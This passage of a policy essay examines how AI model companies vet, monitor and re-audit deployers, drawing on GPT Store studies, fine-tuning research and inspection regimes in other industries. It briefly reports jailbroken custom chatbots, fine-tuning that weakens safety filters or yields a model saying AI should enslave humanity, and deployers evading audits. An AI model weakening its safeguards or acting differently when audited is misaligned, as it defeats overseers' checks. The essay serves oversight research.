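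OpenAI doesn't set a fixed renewal date either. Both companies partly make up for this by adding conditions for people they have already approved. OpenAI gave existing individual users until October 1, 2026 to start using a physical security key or lose their access. From December 15, Anthropic will stop allowing long-lived API keys for Defense Access and will require stronger log-ins. A new model can also bring new conditions, such as the extra approval required for GPT-6 Cyber. But a firm could meet all of these conditions even if it had stopped asking its clients for permission.

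Repeat checks can also go wrong. OpenAI says that it corrected a technical issue in its verification process, removed access from the individual Blue accounts affected, and asked their owners to reapply. In the forum thread *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, one user writes that they had been approved for more than a month, reapplied as instructed and were found ineligible, and that support staff could not restore the earlier result. This is one person's account, and the new check may have been correct. Still, a repeat check can harm an honest tester if nobody can correct its mistakes.

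An annual renewal would cost much less than a full audit. The firm would submit new evidence of its work and an up-to-date list of its qualified testers. This would identify firms whose qualified testers have all left, although a firm determined to lie could still pass.

### Children's products

Under Anthropic's usage policy, products that serve minors "must comply" with the company's guidelines. Its rules for these products have no tiers or seat limits and require no separate approval.

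Anthropic's promise to "periodically audit" these organisations is, as written, stronger than anything in either security program. But its guidelines, dated March 16, 2026, give no audit frequency or results and don't commit the company to publishing results, so readers can't tell how many audits it conducts, if any.

The guidelines also leave unclear what happens to a company that fails. Anthropic may ask a company to add safeguards if the company is missing them and also has a high violation rate. If an auditor finds that a talking toy has no filters and no way to report problems, but few of its conversations have been flagged, the guidelines attach no specific consequence. Anthropic could still act under its general usage policy, but a toymaker reading the guidelines might reasonably conclude that only flagged conversations matter, and a toy that sells a few hundred units may never have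 many of those.

OpenAI puts the burden of proof in a better place, since it can warn a company merely for failing to demonstrate compliance.

### Health and legal advice, and the recipe app

Anthropic has separate requirements for uses that could seriously affect someone's health, legal rights, money or job. They cover medical and legal advice, loans, insurance, hiring and several other areas. If an app tells a user which medicine to take, a qualified person must first review the advice and have the authority to change it. The user must also be told that AI helped produce it. Where the law permits, an insurer can let the model pay a claim in full without human review, but a person must review any decision to refuse one.

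Under these rules, a health app that answers 10,000 personal questions a day would need about 42 reviewers working eight-hour shifts if each answer took two minutes to check. Most apps that promise instant medical advice can't comply.

Yet Anthropic sets no special entry check or audit for these uses. Monitoring can't easily enforce the rule, because API traffic doesn't show whether a nurse read an answer before the patient did. Anthropic could learn a lot by asking the company how many reviewers it employs and comparing the number with its traffic. For example, it wouldn't need a site visit to see that a company with two nurses isn't reviewing all of the 10,000 answers it sends each day.

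The recipe app faces fewer requirements. Its developer signs up, accepts the usage policy, and is subject to the same automated monitoring as every other customer. If the app includes a chatbot, it must tell users that they are talking to an AI, at least at the start of each session or somewhere in the interface. A user's question about knives might be blocked, but Anthropic says that a blocked answer doesn't by itself mean that a customer has broken the rules.

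The table compares the current rules. The entries for high-risk advice describe Anthropic's policy.

| Deployer | Entry check | Monitoring | Re-audit | Grounds for revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security firm using Anthropic's program | Identity or business check, evidence of security work, stated controls; separate approval for each customer service | Automated checks; data retention and human review of flags by default | No fixed date; automatic checks of some controls; Anthropic can review access | Policy violations; serving customers without approval |
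| Security firm using OpenAI's program | Form, business check and eligibility decision; separate route for customer services | Automated checks; zero data retention only by separate arrangement | No fixed date; firm must report changes; OpenAI can demand new assurances | False or outdated information; sharing access; anything OpenAI considers a sufficient threat to its services or business |
| Children's product | No special approval | Automated checks, often with little information about the child | Anthropic promises periodic audits without a frequency; OpenAI reserves the right to audit | Anthropic: ignoring a request for safeguards or a continued high violation rate; OpenAI: breach of its usage policies |
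| Health or legal advice app | No special approval | Automated checks that can't confirm human review | None specified | Breach of the usage policy |
| Ordinary app | Sign-up, with identity checks for some models | Automated checks | None specified | Breach of the usage policy; at OpenAI, also repeated high-risk requests |

### Can deployers be sorted by risk?

Risk-based audit schedules and most of these rules depend on putting each deployer in the right group, and deployers currently do most of that sorting themselves.

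Relying on companies to disclose their use works tolerably for security firms, because those that do can do more with the model. Toymakers gain nothing from disclosure and take on extra duties. A dishonest toymaker therefore has a reason to describe its talking bear as a general chatbot, and a careless one has no reason to mention children. In PIRG's sign-up test, only Anthropic asked about them.

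Model companies could change these incentives by offering useful support to makers of children's products. Anthropic says it may provide a system prompt designed for child safety, but early help with testing would be more valuable. Model companies could also ask every deployer who its product is for and treat a false answer as a breach, as OpenAI already does in its security program.

A developer's honest answers can go out of date when the app changes. For example, the recipe app might add a button that lets the model preheat the oven. Under Anthropic's rules, software is high-risk if it controls, without a person's approval, a heating element that could cause injury. The app would then need a qualified person who can stop the oven at any time, and the oven would have to enforce its own temperature limit. The exception for household devices wouldn't apply, because it covers only cases where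 the worst possible outcome is discomfort or inconvenience, and an oven can start a fire. If the cook has to confirm each command, these requirements don't apply. Whether the app has a confirmation screen can therefore determine which group it belongs to, and the developer may not know that the groups exist.

A security product can become ineligible just as easily. Suppose a firm has Anthropic's approval for a scanner that shows customers a finished list of weaknesses, and then adds a chat box where they can ask questions about the list. Customers can now prompt the model, so the product is now a type that Anthropic doesn't accept. Anthropic has a decent chance of noticing, because customers' questions will appear in traffic that it retains.

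In a health app, Anthropic's high-risk requirements can apply to only part of a conversation. They cover the model's interpretation of a person's own symptoms, but not general information about how a condition works. If a user asks what causes chest pain and then adds that theirs started an hour ago, the requirements apply from the second message. The developer can't identify such messages in advance on a sign-up form, so the app itself has to recognise them and pass them to a qualified person.

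Rule-makers also group products differently. The maths tutor's class-placement feature needs human review under OpenAI's rules and is probably high-risk in the EU. Anthropic's education list covers uses such as admissions and exams that decide graduation, and class placement doesn't obviously fit any of them. A tutoring company that switched from OpenAI's model to Anthropic's might therefore avoid the human review requirement without changing the feature.

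### Capable models and vulnerable users

Model companies can also sort deployers by the model they use, which they already know without relying on deployers to answer honestly. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* let it designate certain models as "Covered Models" with extra terms. OpenAI's security tiers work partly this way. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but a company needs Red for the newer GPT-6.2 Sol.

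For security work, there is good reason to look at the model and its safeguards together. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test of how often models complete advanced attack requests, such as bypassing a log-in or chaining several flaws together. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which customers can use only with Red, completed 95.0%.

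OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber partly to refuse less, so the 95% reflects fewer refusals at least as much as greater skill. The gap doesn't mean that the security model is about 50 times more capable. In a separate test of turning a browser flaw into a full attack, GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue did best under the standard limit on turns. A rule that sorted models only by capability scores would put these two close together, even though GPT-5.6-Cyber is much more useful to a thief because it refuses less.

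Some security researchers complain that Blue's limits leave them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without guardrails, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), which summarises TechCrunch's reporting. The complaint is stronger for routine defence than for break-in tests, because testers can apply for Red.

Sorting by capability is a poor way to classify toys, because their risk comes from the age of the children who use them. A talking bear for four-year-olds would land in the lowest group if it ran on an old, cheap model, even though a weak model's safeguards may be more likely to fail in a long conversation.

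It seems best to ask about both, because the model and its permissions largely determine how much damage a criminal could do with the account, and the setting determines who gets hurt if the product malfunctions. A bank's internal coding tool may need strict control of its keys but no inspection of how it talks to people, while the bear needs that inspection but not such strict control of its keys. A single risk score would hide this difference, and might lead an auditor to question a toy company about API keys when the problem is how its toy talks to children.

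### Which requirement stops which harm

The security programs protect best against stolen access. If a firm replaces its API keys every seven days, a key stolen at a random moment works for three and a half days on average, compared with months or years if the key is never changed. A list of approved network addresses makes a stolen key mostly useless from anywhere else. It is reasonable to require stronger key protection from security firms than from the recipe app, because someone who steals the recipe app's key still faces the normal safeguards. On OpenAI's test, the model completed 95% of advanced attack requests with the security firms' level of access and 1.5% with the normal safeguards.

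They are also fairly good at stopping firms from passing on access. Anthropic's seat limits make it hard to share an account with a sister company, and firms with Red Team or Specialized Access can add only people from the team named in the application. Because each service a firm offers its customers needs separate approval, Anthropic should at least know which services exist. Ordinary deployers are only banned from unauthorised resale, and that ban is much harder to enforce when nobody has counted the users.

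Professional accreditations and client references make it harder to set up a fake security firm in order to misuse a model. If one gets access anyway, Anthropic can examine the retained record. A company set up to collect children's secrets wouldn't need an accreditation to sell a tutoring app, and if its pupils are under 13, OpenAI requires it to use zero data retention, so there would be no such record to examine.

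The rules do least to address carelessness. OpenAI has tried to reduce some of it through training. Its *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to stay within the scope that researchers set, which should help prevent an AI agent from testing systems that nobody asked it to test. Staff who review every result of a managed service may catch other mistakes. But training a model will not make a toymaker answer its complaints or a health app hire enough nurses. Carelessness is probably the main danger with deployers like these, and the only firm commitment to inspect any of them is Anthropic's promise to audit products for minors, which has no date.

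## Whether products stay as they were when approved

Checking a deployer once is enough only if its product stays much like the one the reviewer saw. The invented tutoring company's product changed in four ways within a year. There is decent evidence that real products change too, but much less on how often the changes make a product unsafe.

Who makes the change also matters. A model company knows when it replaces a model and can arrange for every affected product to be retested, but if a deployer stops reading complaints, others may not know.

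### Custom chatbots in OpenAI's GPT Store

OpenAI lets anyone make a "custom GPT", a version of ChatGPT with its own instructions and, optionally, uploaded files and connections to outside services. OpenAI uses software and human reviewers to check each one before it appears in the public GPT Store. Most builders of custom GPTs are much smaller than the deployers discussed so far, but researchers have studied custom GPTs far more closely than those deployers' products.

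In *Towards Safer Chatbots*, Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025) tested 782 custom GPTs, which they found by searching the store for words such as "girlfriend", "hacker" and "homework". For each chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote five prompts that openly asked for something OpenAI's rules forbid. GPT-4o also judged the answers, using the researchers' more detailed versions of those rules. A chatbot failed if it gave even one forbidden answer.

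Of the 782 chatbots, 459 (58.7%) failed. The failure rate was 98.0% for romantic chatbots, about two-thirds for academic ones and 7.4% for cybersecurity ones. The judging seems reliable, since GPT-4o agreed with a human on 39 of 40 exchanges. But the search words tended to turn up chatbots likely to break the rules, so the 58.7% doesn't apply to the whole store.

A test on a single date can't show whether a chatbot passed a proper review and then got worse. Most of these failures probably existed from the start, though. A reviewer could suspect from the name alone that a chatbot called a "girlfriend" breaks the ban on romantic companions, although a builder can rename a chatbot after publishing it. Rodriguez and colleagues also gave the same prompts to ChatGPT without any customisation. They could compare 382 of the failures with plain GPT-4, which also failed in 348 (91%) of those cases.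 The builders' instructions probably didn't cause those failures, before or after the review, but the model itself could have changed since then.

Shen, Shen and colleagues came closer to following products over time in *GPTRACKER*. They collected the store's listings every two weeks from March to October 2024, covering 755,297 chatbots. Using a language model and two human reviewers, they identified 2,051 chatbots (about 0.3%) whose names, descriptions or suggested questions broke OpenAI's rules. According to *GPTRACKER*, an earlier manual review of 1,000 chatbots, *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024), had found eight. Both figures leave out chatbots that break the rules only in conversation, so the true rate is probably higher.

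Products in the store change after review. After OpenAI introduced GPT-4o and new tools in May 2024, builders updated their chatbots on a large scale, both those that broke the rules and those that didn't. But the listings don't show the system prompt, so an outsider can't tell whether an update corrected a spelling mistake or removed a safeguard.

Shen and colleagues reported 1,804 chatbots to OpenAI, and 1,316 of them were gone two weeks later. One builder who had lost a chatbot soon published another with nearly the same title, minus the word "JAILBROKEN". OpenAI told Rodriguez and colleagues to report each chatbot through a public form, and only seven were gone after two weeks. The larger removal is a good argument for checking again even if products never change, because the second review found more than a thousand chatbots that the original review had let through or that had changed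 since.

Some of the store's requirements are also easy to meet on paper. *Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* (2025) reports that OpenAI requires a chatbot that uses an outside service to link to a privacy policy, but doesn't enforce any review of the policy's contents. Of 109 outside services, 92 had a policy that the researchers could open. Nine links were invalid. One was a placeholder that can never have worked, but some of the others may have worked when the builder published the chatbot. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024) examined 4,592 connections to outside services and found that only 5.8% clearly disclosed the data they collected. Several collected passwords, which OpenAI forbids.

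### When the model company changes the model

Developers write and test a system prompt with one model, but the next model may interpret the same words differently. *AI Assurance* (2026) notes that a newer model may follow some instructions more strictly or apply its safety rules more aggressively. A single user question often triggers several requests to a model, such as a safety check, a search and the final answer, and the developer has to retest each one. *AI Assurance* puts the life of a model version at 12 to 18 months. A product on sale for five years would therefore go through three or four model replacements, even if its maker changed nothing else.

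Model companies give notice before retiring a model, but they may not give notice of other changes. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines what nine model companies disclose about changes after release. DeepSeek, a Chinese model company, kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. A deployer that used this name throughout would have switched models repeatedly without changing its own code.

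All nine companies also offer dated or numbered versions, so a careful deployer can usually avoid this. But the filters and other software around the model can still change. At most four of the nine companies documented changes in the behaviour of existing versions, and only two specifically flagged changes that affected safety. The filters also depend on the host. Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API doesn't have. If the tutoring company moved from Azure to OpenAI's API to save money, it would lose that filter even though the model is nominally the same.

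An auditor can't easily fill this gap with the model company's published safety tests. OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but doesn't specify which of the dated versions in OpenAI's API it covers. None of the nine companies gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests is the one the company tested. Anthropic comes closest, since it names a fixed version in its reports.

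Few studies directly measure how a new model changes the safety of a finished product. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual test of several Claude models on programming tasks. Some newer models failed tasks that older ones had handled. One database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The researchers took this as a sign of unannounced changes to the infrastructure, but it could also have been chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) points out that an unchanged model can give different results on two runs, because models' answers vary and the AI judges make mistakes.

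*RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure for comparing two versions of a system:

*D* = Pr[*g*₁(*x*) ≠ *g*₂(*x*)]

Here *x* is a test request, and *g*₁(*x*) and *g*₂(*x*) are the types of outcome that the old and new versions produce, such as answering, declining or passing the user to a person. *D* is the share of requests for which the type of outcome changes. Suppose the tutoring company keeps 1,000 test questions and the type of outcome changes for 40 of them under the new model. Then *D* is 4%, and someone should read those 40. The new model may well have handled most of them better. The company should also run the old model twice on the same questions, because if 30 outcomes change between those two runs, most of the 40 changes are probably random variation.

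*D* misses any change that leaves the type of outcome the same. For example, if a nine-year-old mentions trouble at home, a tutor's reply counts as "answered" whether it changes the subject or asks for more details. *RADE* therefore recommends scoring the content of answers separately.

Replacing a model is easier to handle because the deployer can run the old and new models side by side before the switch. OpenAI could require before-and-after results from every maker of a children's product when it retires a model. Unannounced changes are harder because the deployer has no release date to work from. Abraham and Bucknall want model companies to disclose changes to components such as filters and system prompts within a fixed period, and to repeat their full safety evaluation when a model's dangerous abilities or its refusals change a lot. Until model companies do this, a deployer could rerun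 its stored tests every week.

### When the deployer changes the product

Fine-tuning is the best-measured change that a deployer can make, and it can weaken a model's safeguards even when the training data is harmless. *SafeTune* (2026) summarises studies that found this effect in a frontier model and in several families of open-weight models. Even a tutoring company that trained only on good maths lessons would therefore have to retest the model.

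Fine-tuning can also weaken safety filters. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) reports that fine-tuning safety-filter models on harmless data raised the share of successful attacks from 9.2% to 17.1% across four sets of tests. The increase ranged from about 3 to 13 percentage points depending on the set, so an auditor who used only one could have found a small problem or a large one.

The deployer's choice of training data still matters a great deal. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned two models on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. Training on harmful advice made the models more self-interested and more willing to comply with harmful requests, and it changed them far more than training on correct advice did. A single overall score would have missed the change,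 because it was concentrated in a few kinds of behaviour. The paper also cites earlier work in which a model trained to write insecure code began to say, in reply to unrelated questions, that AI should enslave humanity. That finding is relevant to security firms, which may have plenty of insecure code to train on.

These are laboratory results, and they don't show how often deployers fine-tune a product after approval or how many of those products become unsafe. A model company knows when a deployer fine-tunes through the company's own service and can then require a new test, but it doesn't know when a deployer fine-tunes a downloaded open-weight model.

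Most deployers probably change the system prompt far more often than they fine-tune. The GPT Store gives a rough idea of what instructions alone can do. Rodriguez and colleagues compared 688 of its chatbots with plain GPT-4. The customised version failed where the plain model passed in 34 cases, and the reverse happened in 14, so customisation changed the verdict only about 7% of the time, usually for the worse. Some of those differences may be noise, and comparing a chatbot with a plain model isn't the same as comparing it before and after an edit.

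None of these measurements covers lapses outside the model, such as the toymaker's unpaid contractor.

### Facebook and Cambridge Analytica

Facebook gave outside companies access to its users' data long before model companies sold access to language models. From 2010, developers could build apps that collected data through Facebook's API, and by 2012 there were more than 36 million such apps. An app could collect data about the person who installed it and about that person's friends, even if they hadn't installed it.

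One of these apps supplied data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. According to a complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2019), the app collected profile data from about 250,000 to 270,000 users and 50 to 65 million of their friends. The FTC alleged that the app's users had consented because of false statements. Cambridge Analytica used the data to score people's personalities and match them with voter records.

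Facebook had done little to check apps like this. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) alleged that developers generally ticked a box agreeing to the rules. A program confirmed that each app had a working link to a privacy policy, but Facebook didn't check whether the policy complied with its rules. When Facebook found violations, its response depended partly on the developer's financial value to the company. In March 2018 it began investigating possible misuse but couldn't establish where most of the data had gone. Facebook settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

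The case is better evidence of what happens when rules change than of good developers turning bad, since Facebook had hardly established that they were good in the first place. In April 2014 Facebook announced that apps could no longer collect data about users' friends, but it let existing apps continue for another year. The FTC says this made the app "much more attractive" to Cambridge Analytica. More than two dozen other developers kept their access for longer, a few until June 2018. An old approval can therefore become inadequate even if the product stays the same. The EU AI Act creates a similar problem by exempting high-risk products already on sale.

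The 2019 settlement led to the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020), which requires much of what supporters of repeat audits want for AI deployers. Every year, outside developers must certify that they follow Facebook's rules and state why they need each type of data. A developer that doesn't certify has at most 30 days to fix this before it loses access. Facebook must also review developers manually, scan them automatically, and audit or otherwise test their compliance at least every 12 months. When it punishes a violation, Facebook may consider the violation's seriousness, the developer's malice or past violations, and the law, but not the developer's financial value to Facebook.

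Facebook's own safeguards needed checking too. In 2018 the company promised to stop sending an app new private data about any user who hadn't used the app for 90 days. In June 2020 an engineer discovered that a coding oversight had let some of this data through, according to the FTC's *Preliminary Finding of Facts in Support of the Order to Show Cause*.

### The missing failure rate

No one has published a figure for how often deployers pass a check and later fall out of compliance. The GPT Store studies mix old faults with new ones, and the fine-tuning experiments don't cover a representative set of products. Facebook's yearly checks should have produced useful figures, but the FTC redacted most of the pages in its public findings that covered outside developers.

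If harmful changes affected 1% of toys a year, rather than the 20% assumed in the earlier interval formula, the best gap between audits would increase from about five months to two years.

A model company could estimate what share of products stop passing its tests in the year after approval. It would choose 300 newly approved products at random, check that they pass at the start, and repeat the same tests every three months for a year. If 18% failed at some point, the estimate would be accurate to within about four percentage points. The company would have to include products that later closed or switched to another model company, since they may be the worst ones.

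If a product fails after both its model and its system prompt have changed, testers could look for the cause by running the old prompt on the new model and the new prompt on the old model. If the old prompt also fails on the new model, the model change probably caused the failure. If the new prompt also fails on the old model, the deployer's edit probably did. Testers would have to do this before the old model is shut down.

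Automated testing would be cheap. Rodriguez and colleagues spent $10.06 on testing all 782 chatbots, or about 1.3 cents each, so four rounds of equally short tests on 300 products would cost about $15. Such short tests would miss safeguards that weaken in long conversations, and they can't show whether anyone reads complaints. To check both, auditors would have to test a smaller random sample at length and visit the companies.

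Some of the data may already exist. Every year, Google reassesses apps that can read people's Gmail messages, so it could publish how many passed one year and failed the next. Anthropic could publish the same figure for the children's products it has promised to audit, along with the number of audits and whether each failure came from a new model, an edit by the deployer, or a fault the previous auditor missed.

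## Whether repeat inspections improve compliance

Nobody seems to have published a controlled study comparing the products of re-audited AI deployers with those of similar deployers that were left alone. The best experiments on inspection come from American workplaces and Indian factories. Europe's rules for medical devices and Google's rules for apps show how routine re-checks work in practice, but neither has a comparison group.

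The nearest case in AI is an outside audit of software that guessed people's gender from photographs. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes how two researchers, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested products from companies including IBM and Microsoft on a diverse set of faces. The bias they found put pressure on the companies to act, but that pressure came from publicity. Without a comparison group, it is also hard to tell how much the products would have improved anyway.

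A model company could run the missing study fairly easily. Anthropic has promised to audit products for minors and presumably can't audit them all at once. If it audited deployers in random order, the ones still waiting would form a comparison group. If 18% of products failed a test after a year without a re-audit and 9% failed after a year with one, Anthropic would need about 220 products in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

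### Workplace inspections chosen at random

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency chose some of its inspections in dangerous industries at random. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of the inspected firms with 409 similar ones. They found that inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period they studied. They found no loss of jobs or sales, and the inspected firms were no more likely to close.

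The agency chose the firms to inspect at random, but the researchers had to choose the comparison group themselves because they didn't know which other firms had been in the draw. The US Department of Labor's review, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, therefore rates the study's evidence as "moderate".

The same researchers later studied a federal program that assigned inspections by a true lottery, covering 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates between 2001 and 2010. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* reports that an inspection reduced serious injuries by 4% over about four years, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. Chance alone would produce a result this large about 7% of the time, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better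 Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) gives a higher figure of 9%, or 2.4 injuries over five years.

Part of the gap probably arises because about a quarter of the workplaces that lost the lottery had an inspection within the next three years anyway, and the lower estimate doesn't adjust for that. Each inspection cost the agency about $3,400, or roughly $4,250 per serious injury prevented on the lower estimate and $1,400 on the higher one. Both figures are low for preventing a serious injury, though employers also had to pay for any repairs.

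These studies are good evidence that an inspector's visit can make an ordinary company safer. They are weaker evidence that repeat visits help, because they mostly compare firms that had an inspection with firms that didn't. If the effect of one visit lasts five years, a second visit the following year may add little.

I would not expect the effect to last that long for AI products, though. A guard bolted onto a saw usually stays there, but a tutoring company can undo a fix to its system prompt in a minute, and switching to a new model can accidentally undo it. Changes to the organisation, such as hiring someone to read complaints, may last longer.

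Inspectors often make companies keep better records, so a company's own injury log can show more injuries after an inspection even if the workplace has become safer. In the California study, Levine and his co-authors avoided this problem by using insurance claims. A tutoring company that starts reading the complaints it receives after an audit will likewise record more of them. Researchers studying re-audits should therefore judge products by test conversations that outsiders conduct, not by the deployer's own incident count.

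### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit since 1996. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollution. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports.

The audits were still unreliable. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) sent independent engineers to remeasure the same pollutants and found that 29% of ordinary audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013) reports that 59% of plants broke the limit for particulates, a type of air pollution, but ordinary audits cited only 7%. Plants paid an average of about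 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors probably never took all the measurements.

The researchers worked with the state regulator to test a different arrangement on about half of 473 plants over two years. It had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, which was enough to do the work.
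- Engineers made unannounced *back-checks*, repeating 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to report a reading over the limit as compliant. Some auditing firms that worked under both arrangements at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement is unlikely to be explained by the experiment attracting more honest auditors.

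The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives as a 28% reduction. But the share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. Nearly all of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, probably because more honest audits gave them a much stronger reason to fear penalties than other plants had. Plants that exceeded the limit by less than half received a closure warning or lost their electricity in under 10% of cases, compared with over 70% for plants at more than ten times the limit.

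Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped in the season when the bonus began, which is some evidence that the bonus had an effect. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor with a higher fee and no back-checks could take the money without reporting more accurately, and a plant that could still choose its auditor would look for a lenient one.

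They estimate that the reform costs about $1,300 per plant and brings $7,300 in benefits, though both figures rest on strong assumptions. Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors statewide in 2015, with plants paying a fixed price. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules that also assign auditors at random but leave the fees to later guidelines.

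### Applying back-checks to AI products

AI audits have almost the same conflict of interest. A toymaker that chooses and pays its auditor can look for one who will test the toy by chatting with it for only ten minutes. A model company that audits its own customers has a similar problem, since it may lose a customer that fails.

*What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) describes another weakness, which auditors of AI hiring tools in New York City have seen first-hand: they rely on data from the company they are auditing. It proposes that regulators fully re-examine a small percentage of audited systems by running each one alongside its developers and auditors. This is close to a back-check, and it would make submitting invented data much riskier.

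Back-checks are harder to interpret for a language model than for a chimney. Chimney pollution varies from day to day, but the law sets a numerical limit, and the first and second inspectors use the same instruments. Two honest auditors might disagree about whether an AI teddy bear's answer was suitable for a four-year-old, and the bear may give them different answers to the same question.

Suppose a toy gives an unsuitable answer in 5% of test conversations. An honest auditor who holds 20 conversations has a 36% chance of finding nothing wrong. A back-checker who then holds another 20 has a 64% chance of finding at least one unsuitable answer. So in about 23% of cases (0.36 × 0.64), the back-check would make an honest auditor look dishonest or careless. With 100 conversations each, this falls to about 0.6%.

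Running a hundred automated text conversations costs very little, but a hundred hour-long conversations with a talking toy are expensive. So for toys, it would be better to compare an auditor's results across many products before cutting the auditor's pay. The auditor should also save the full conversations and record the model version and system prompt, because the product may have changed by the time the back-checker arrives.

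### When twice as many inspections did little

During the audit experiment, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues also tested whether more frequent inspections by the regulator itself would improve compliance. They doubled the inspection rate for one group of plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018).

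The extra visits were assigned at random, so they mostly went to the wrong plants. When the regulator's staff chose which plants to inspect, half of the plants had less than one inspection a year, while the ones staff expected to be dirtiest might have ten. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits staff chose. In simulations based on the experiment, inspections targeted by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

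This is a reason not to spread audits evenly over all deployers, since a random visit would usually land on something like the recipe app. But targeting audits requires good information, and Duflo and colleagues found that even the regulator had poor information on pollution. A model company is better placed because it can read system prompts and count flagged requests, at least for deployers without zero data retention. It knows much less about what deployers do internally, such as whether a toymaker has stopped reading the complaints it receives.

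Johnson, Levine and Toffel argue in *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024) that the US workplace regulator relies too much on past injuries when it chooses where to inspect. They estimate that it could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same budget by using machine learning to choose the workplaces where a visit would help most. Past results are probably an even worse guide for auditing AI products, which may have a new model and a new owner by the next audit. But nobody could train a machine learning system to choose which deployers to audit yet, because it would need the results of many earlier audits.

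Some random audits are still worthwhile, because they show how common a problem is. If a share *p* of products is faulty and an audit always finds the fault, *n* random audits will find at least one faulty product with probability:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which concerns audits inside AI labs, shows that 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure if 25% of cases would fail, but 228 are needed if only 2% would. A small number of random audits can therefore reveal a widespread lapse among makers of children's products, but random audits are a poor way to find a single security firm that attacks networks without permission.

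### Medical devices after the PIP scandal

In Europe, private organisations called *notified bodies* assess many medical devices before sale and inspect the manufacturers afterwards. Governments designate and supervise these bodies, but the manufacturer applies to one and pays for its audits. This system failed in the case of the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), which secretly filled breast implants with industrial-grade instead of medical-grade silicone to increase its profits (Leonard, 2017).

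Notified bodies already had the right to make surprise visits, but according to a European Commission document that Pinsent Masons quotes, "in most cases these audits did not take place". OpenAI reserves a similar right to audit products for minors, which puts little pressure on companies if OpenAI doesn't use it.

After the scandal, the European Commission told notified bodies, in its *Commission Recommendation of 24 September 2013* (2013), to make unannounced visits in addition to the yearly surveillance audits. The text that Devine reproduces calls for these visits at least once every three years, and more often for high-risk devices. According to MedTech Intelligence, each visit takes at least two auditors and at least one day, and the manufacturer pays for it. Certificates last at most five years, during which auditors must sample every category of device the certificate covers.

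Two of the instructions would suit AI deployers. Where the raw material could create a risk, auditors should compare the amount a company has bought or made with the number of products it has finished. For example, they would question an implant maker that had bought too little medical-grade silicone for the number of implants it made. An auditor at a security firm could compare the number of attack tests in the API logs with the number of signed client permissions. Auditors may also visit an important subcontractor without notice. Such a visit would quickly reveal if a toymaker had stopped paying the subcontractor to read worrying conversations.

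Unannounced inspections are easier to arrange for AI products, but a dishonest deployer that recognises an auditor's account could give it a stricter system prompt than other users get. Auditors should therefore use ordinary accounts and change them often.

It is hard to know how well the European system works. PIP's fraud shows that the old checks could miss a serious violation, but there is no comparison group for estimating how many similar frauds the new visits have prevented.

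The EU may now relax the system. In December 2025 the Commission proposed holding surveillance audits only every two years and making unannounced visits only "for-cause", Emergo by UL reports. Certificates would normally have no end date, and periodic reviews would replace full recertification. Osborne Clarke says the current five-year limit on certificates has contributed to bottlenecks, because many devices need reassessment at about the same time. The plan was still a proposal in June, when the industry group MedTech Europe (2026) defended it, arguing that it would focus scrutiny where the risk is higher.

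The bottlenecks are a good reason to stagger renewals or replace some with narrower reviews, but a much weaker reason to limit surprise visits. Packaging Digest (2015) reports that before PIP, notified bodies rarely made unannounced visits unless they had specific cause. The proposal would bring back something close to that practice, and a company that hides its fraud well may give inspectors no cause to visit until people are hurt.

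### Google's yearly app assessments

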